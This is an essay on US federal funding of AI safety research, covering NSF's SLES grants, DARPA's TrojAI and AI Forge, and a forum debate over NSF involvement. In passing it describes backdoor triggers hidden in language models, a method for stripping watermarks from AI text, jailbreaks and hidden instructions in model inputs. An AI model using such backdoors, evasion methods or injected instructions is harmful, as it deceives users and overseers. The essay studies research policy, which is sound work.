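The military uses these terms even more broadly. The Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* says the agency wants AI that is trustworthy enough to make life-or-death recommendations to soldiers. Such a system has to be accurate, so much of the work of making military AI more capable could count as research on trustworthiness. For FY2025, the White House requested an additional $310 million for a DARPA initiative called AI Forward, which it described as research on "trustworthy technology". Counting that request as safety research would raise estimates of federal safety spending by roughly a tenth of the entire AI research budget.

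Counting academic papers raises the same difficulty. Researchers at Georgetown University found that 5 per cent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 2 per cent of AI research overall, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). They used a broad definition that went beyond catastrophic risks, and had to judge which papers an expert would consider "highly relevant". Their 5 per cent is well below the Federation's 10 to 15 per cent, although they counted papers rather than money.

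The count shrinks most when it is limited to work on advanced general models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Federation urged the NSF to concentrate on these models but had no separate category for them, and all the grants in its sample predate ChatGPT's release. Among the programmes outside SLES, the $9 million Fabric is the clearest example of such work. DARPA's AIQ programme also invited proposals for mathematical guarantees on the performance of generative AI, and TrojAI's teams turned to large language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. The amount of funding for this work is not known for either programme.

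Whether such a narrow count is fair depends on how well methods developed for other systems carry over, which TrojAI tested more directly than most programmes. Reese and colleagues report that techniques for finding trojans in image-recognition models often failed on language models. The general idea might still apply, but the teams had to do significant new work each time they changed domain. Large language models were harder still, because they accept so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. This made the older detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

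## Whether the money went to the right research

Most of the SLES money went to research on robots, vehicles and similar machines, or on the learning methods that control them. Eight of the 11 first-round projects in NSF's summaries fit that description, counting one on power grids. Two others, one at Harvard and one at UCLA and Illinois, concern generative AI. The last, at Wisconsin, is about recognising data unlike a model's training data, which is equally useful for chatbots and cars.

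For most second-round projects, the best evidence of the subject is a talk title on the ASSET Center's agenda for the February 2025 meeting of SLES investigators. Judging by those titles, the round was more varied than the first, but no project was clearly about generative AI.

| Subject | First round | Second round (confirmed and likely projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and their controllers | Princeton; Virginia; Virginia Tech and Berkeley; Pennsylvania and Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Nebraska and Augusta | Purdue; Georgia Tech; New Hampshire |
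| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and matching AI behaviour to what people want | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania | Utah; Oregon State |
| Generative AI | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois | None identified |
| Other | Wisconsin (unfamiliar data) | Southern California (groups of agents); Illinois (networks that process graphs); Illinois (editing trained models); Ohio State (long-term safety of people and AI together) |

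If the two generative AI projects were of average size, they received about $2 million of the first round's $10.9 million. Other projects were relevant to advanced general models too. Utah's talk was about guarantees for systems that learn their reward, and Oregon State's was about bringing an agent's behaviour into line with human norms. Both subjects are close to the problem of the cleaning robot that faces the wall, which developers of language models also have because they train their models with rewards. It would therefore be a little harsh for someone worried mainly about advanced general models to complain that SLES was small and that less than a fifth of it was relevant.

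The NSF had invited research on interpretability, but none of the 11 first-round summaries mentions it. In the second round, only the Illinois project on editing trained models looks close to interpretability research.

The NSF had not asked for this mix. In the solicitation, it named health care, criminal justice and finance as possible settings, and welcomed work on general models that others could adapt to many uses. But according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report on that year's meeting, most of the investigators came from control theory, formal methods or research on computer-controlled machines. The application rules probably favoured them, because applicants had to state a precise safety property and explain how they would check it. That is easier for a car, where the property can be a minimum distance from pedestrians, than for a chatbot. Nobody has a formula for whether a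 chatbot's advice is harmful, because that depends on who is asking and why.

### What some of the projects did

The Nebraska and Augusta project is a good example of the mathematical approach. Its abstract, in Augusta University's records, describes two ways to answer whether a system is safe. One is a yes or no, and the other is a number, used when the environment is too uncertain for a plain yes. The researchers planned to develop a language for writing safety requirements that involve time and probability, along with tools for checking neural networks against those requirements. They would then test the tools on small self-driving cars.

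In slides from early 2025, Augusta University's Weiming Xiang reported progress on making neural networks easier to check. The usual method is to calculate a "reachable set", which contains every state the system could get into from a given range of starting points. If the set contains no dangerous states, the system is safe. The calculation takes a lot of computing power for large networks, and shortcuts make the set too large, so it may include dangerous states the system could never reach.

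Xiang's team replaced one network of 200 neurons with several networks of 20. Each small network handles one region of the system's movement, and explicit rules determine when to switch. For recordings of human handwriting motions, the slides give computation times of 0.08 to 3.6 per cent, apparently of the time the single network took. The estimate of which states the system could reach was also tighter. On data from an industrial robot with six joints, the small networks predicted its movements more accurately than the single network did.

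The team's other result concerns compression, which developers use to make a network smaller and cheaper to run. Suppose somebody has verified the original network *f*₁ and wants to know whether the compressed version *f*₂ is still safe. The team calculates the largest difference between their outputs over the whole set *X* of permitted inputs:

ρ = max ‖*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)‖, for all *x* in *X*

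If the original network never steers a car closer than 50 centimetres to the kerb, and compression can shift the car's position by at most 10 centimetres, the compressed version will stay at least 40 centimetres away and doesn't need to be verified from scratch. The team tried this on eight standard compression methods, using two image-recognition networks, and then retrained the compressed networks to bring them closer to the originals.

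Companies also compress language models, so the question is a practical one for them, but the method is far from answering it. The larger of the two test networks had 16 layers with trainable parameters, and *Science of Safe AI* describes strong formal bounds for large language models as difficult to achieve in practice.

The Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State team worked on "distributional" reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the best average reward, which can hide rare disasters. For example, one way of driving might score 10 on every trip, while another scores 11.2 on 99 trips out of 100 and minus 100 on the one that ends in a crash. The second has a slightly higher average, about 10.1. A distributional method estimates the whole spread of outcomes, so a developer can limit the crashes.

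Purdue's second-round project relies on testing instead of proof. According to CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, the researchers planned to generate realistic traffic scenarios automatically and search them for ones that end in a collision. They would then trace each collision to the part of the software responsible (perception, prediction, planning or control), repair it, and measure the improvement in simulation and on physical vehicles. Finding and fixing crashes this way is worthwhile, but it does not put a firm limit on how many remain.

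Harvard's project was supposed to produce mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. At the 2025 meeting, Harvard's Hanlin Zhang presented a negative result, "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise text or images as a particular model's output. A strong watermark is one that nobody can remove without spoiling the output.

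The argument against strong watermarks is based on the assumption that an attacker can make small changes to a text and judge whether it is still as good. The attacker makes random changes, keeps those that don't make the text worse, and continues until the text is practically a random choice from all the good answers to the question. Most good answers don't carry the watermark, because otherwise the detector would constantly flag human writing, so the final text probably doesn't carry it either. The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works, and can use a weaker model than the one that wrote the text, since editing and judging are easier than writing.

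This finding is useful for a government deciding whether to rely on watermarks to identify AI-generated material, but it does not help keep a model to its intended behaviour, the project's stated aim.

### The exclusion of attacks

Zhang's result is about an attacker, which is a little surprising because the programme excluded research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". The exclusion makes more sense for cars than for chatbots. Bad weather isn't designed to exploit a car's weak points, so it is reasonable to ask how often the car fails in the conditions it is likely to meet.

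A low average failure rate gives little protection against users who are trying to make a chatbot fail. Suppose its safeguards fail on one prompt in ten million. Ordinary users will hardly ever see a failure, and a guarantee with an error rate δ of one in ten million would look excellent. But an attacker can search for that prompt and post it online for thousands of people to use.

Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads, or tamper with its training data. The NSF may have excluded such attacks because its cybersecurity programme, SaTC, already covered security research. DARPA's GARD and IARPA's TrojAI programmes also funded work on attacks. The subject therefore still received federal money, but the exclusion separated it from the research on safety guarantees, and a guarantee for a chatbot is of little use if it ignores attackers.

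The researchers seem to have noticed this. One of the four working groups at the 2025 meeting was about attacks and defences, and *Science of Safe AI* says that attacks on generative AI have an "outsize role" in discussions of safety. One poster was about jailbreaking robots controlled by language models, so the exclusion was becoming hard to justify even in robotics.

### The argument that NSF money would do harm

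In *Action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Murphy (2022) asked readers to help persuade the NSF to make AI safety a topic of its Convergence Accelerator, a different programme from SLES. Murphy posted it on 20 January 2022, 13 months before the SLES solicitation, and quoted Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who said that a similar coordinated effort had led the NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021. That had brought in $9 million of federal funding, some for Dori-Hacohen's own research. Some people in AI safety, however, did not want the NSF in the field at all.

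Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied the next day that NSF involvement was "likely net-negative for the world". On 26 January he gave a "very very rough outline" of his reasons. He argued that AI safety already had so much money that even a substantial NSF contribution would add little. He had talked to several people who had accepted government grants, and thought that all of them regretted it because of what the grants did to their research. He also believed that the NSF and similar funders had derailed whole fields, such as nanotechnology, by distorting researchers' incentives. More tentatively, he worried that prestigious research on the dangers of very capable AI would encourage a race to build it.

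A commenter called Larks predicted that the best safety researchers would go to charitable funders, because at least four large ones were already struggling to find enough good applicants and paid out faster than the NSF, which could take more than six months. Larks expected NSF grants to go mostly to academics in neighbouring fields who could "reframe their research" as safety.

Murphy accepted that some money would be wasted but thought that the good research would be worth it. He argued that the surplus of charitable money might not last if more researchers entered the field. He also suggested asking the NSF to fund something concrete, such as mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of how a network computes its answers, because researchers would be less able to stray from the topic. Larks was unconvinced, arguing that the Convergence Accelerator had only $12.5 million and that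 existing charities could fund the good proposals even if they totalled $170 million, or 2 per cent of the NSF's budget.

Neither side had much evidence. Habryka did not name the grant recipients or explain what had happened in nanotechnology, and people who regret a grant may be more likely to talk about it than people who were satisfied. Dori-Hacohen's example shows that researchers can influence the NSF's choice of topics, but it does not show whether the research was any good.

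SLES gives a partial test of these predictions. Larks was right that most of the grants would go to established academics from neighbouring fields. But "reframe" is unfair to many of them. Control engineers were working on how to keep machines out of dangerous states long before people worried about chatbots, and they could call that work safety without relabelling it, though it was not the kind of safety Larks had in mind. Murphy's remedy remains untested, since the NSF mentioned interpretability in the solicitation but did not require it.

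Habryka's broader claim of harm has less support. A $20 million programme that mostly funded control engineers was unlikely to change the incentives of people studying language models. Open Philanthropy, one of the main charitable funders in AI safety, also put $5 million through the NSF, so it evidently did not think NSF involvement was bad.

### The argument that companies and charities will not do enough

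Americans for Responsible Innovation argued nearly the opposite in 2026, calling on Congress to fund the research that companies and charities were not doing. The group's analyst Aaron Dorshow argued that the charities' work was limited in breadth as well as money, and that only the federal government could sustain funding on the necessary scale. Dorshow's model was the Human Genome Project, which produced public knowledge that other scientists built on.

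*Science of Safe AI* uses the same economic argument to recommend the subject to government-funded academics. Many people at that meeting depended on such grants, so they were hardly neutral, but whether the argument is sound does not depend on who makes it.

The claim about breadth is weaker. The projects featured in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, include work on guardrails for advanced models, the long-term behaviour of agents and the risks of several agents interacting. They cover a wider range of language-model research than SLES did. Scale and continuity are stronger arguments for federal money.

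Habryka and Dorshow mainly disagree about what is in short supply. More grants will help if the shortage is of money or computing power, but will mostly pay for weaker projects if it is of good researchers. Dorshow also points out that the research is exceptionally hard. Interpretability methods explain only part of what a model does, and nobody has a defence that reliably withstands attacks. Much work therefore remains, but its difficulty is not evidence that more grants would get it done.

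Dorshow's argument for public funding does not fit SLES well. The NSF had excluded one of the two fields that Dorshow describes as lagging, and no first-round project was clearly about the other. A person could agree with Dorshow about the need for public funding and still think that SLES had funded the wrong things.

### Grant terminations since 2025

In April 2025 the NSF began terminating grants it considered out of line with its new priorities, including many on diversity and misinformation. SLES projects were not obvious targets, although the Purdue and Augusta abstracts mention recruiting students from underrepresented groups.

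The Nebraska and Augusta project appears to have survived. Augusta's records list its $270,913 award as active, with an end date of 30 November 2026. The grant-search site FindGrants has a copy of an NSF record with the same abstract, a new award number, a value of up to $400,000 and an end date of 31 July 2027. The NSF often issues a new number when a researcher moves a grant to another university, and may have done so here. This is not much evidence about whether the other 19 or so projects survived.

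### AI Forge

In June 2026 the NSF returned to AI safety research with AI Forge, a programme it developed with DARPA, the US military's research agency. The two agencies work closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. DARPA lists three research areas: interpretability, AI control (keeping a system's behaviour reliable and within limits) and adversarial robustness. AI Forge therefore covers the main subjects that SLES had neglected or excluded.

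| | SLES | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | Excluded | One of three main subjects |
| Largest grant | $1.5 million over up to four years | $1.5 million over one year, in the first cycle |
| Applications per university | No limit | One per cycle |
| Who chooses | NSF staff, advised by outside experts | A governing council, after teams present their ideas in person or online |
| AI companies | Could not apply | Helped to define the problems and belong to the forum |
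| Purpose | Basic research on safe systems | National security |

DARPA at first told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. AI Forge gives the lower cap for the first cycle in its published questions and answers, where it also tells applicants to leave computing costs out of their main budget. At the cap, a team would have four times as much to spend per year as the largest SLES projects, as well as the use of advanced models. In return, it has to show results within 12 months. That is suitable for trying out a promising technique, but it would be difficult to train a doctoral student or develop a new theory in that time.

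The involvement of companies could make the research more relevant, because AI developers often know much more than university researchers about how the largest models fail in use. Eight leading developers helped to write the list of problems, along with military and intelligence officials. But the companies could steer public money towards work they would have paid for anyway. DARPA tells them that they can "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent" on problems that come before commercial competition. If the programme keeps to such problems, it fits Dorshow's argument well, and so does the preference for open-source licences, which would let everybody use the results.

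The military purpose is harder to reconcile with Habryka's concerns. Of the 13 government sponsors that AI Forge lists, all but the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation are defence or intelligence bodies. NSF says the programme rests on the principle that such research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The sponsors see faster adoption as the benefit of making AI reliable, but somebody who fears an arms race would see it as a harm, even if each system were safer than it would otherwise have been.

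Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before they join the pitch stage. Because the field has so many foreign students and researchers, these rules could exclude some of the best people.

In August 2026 the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.
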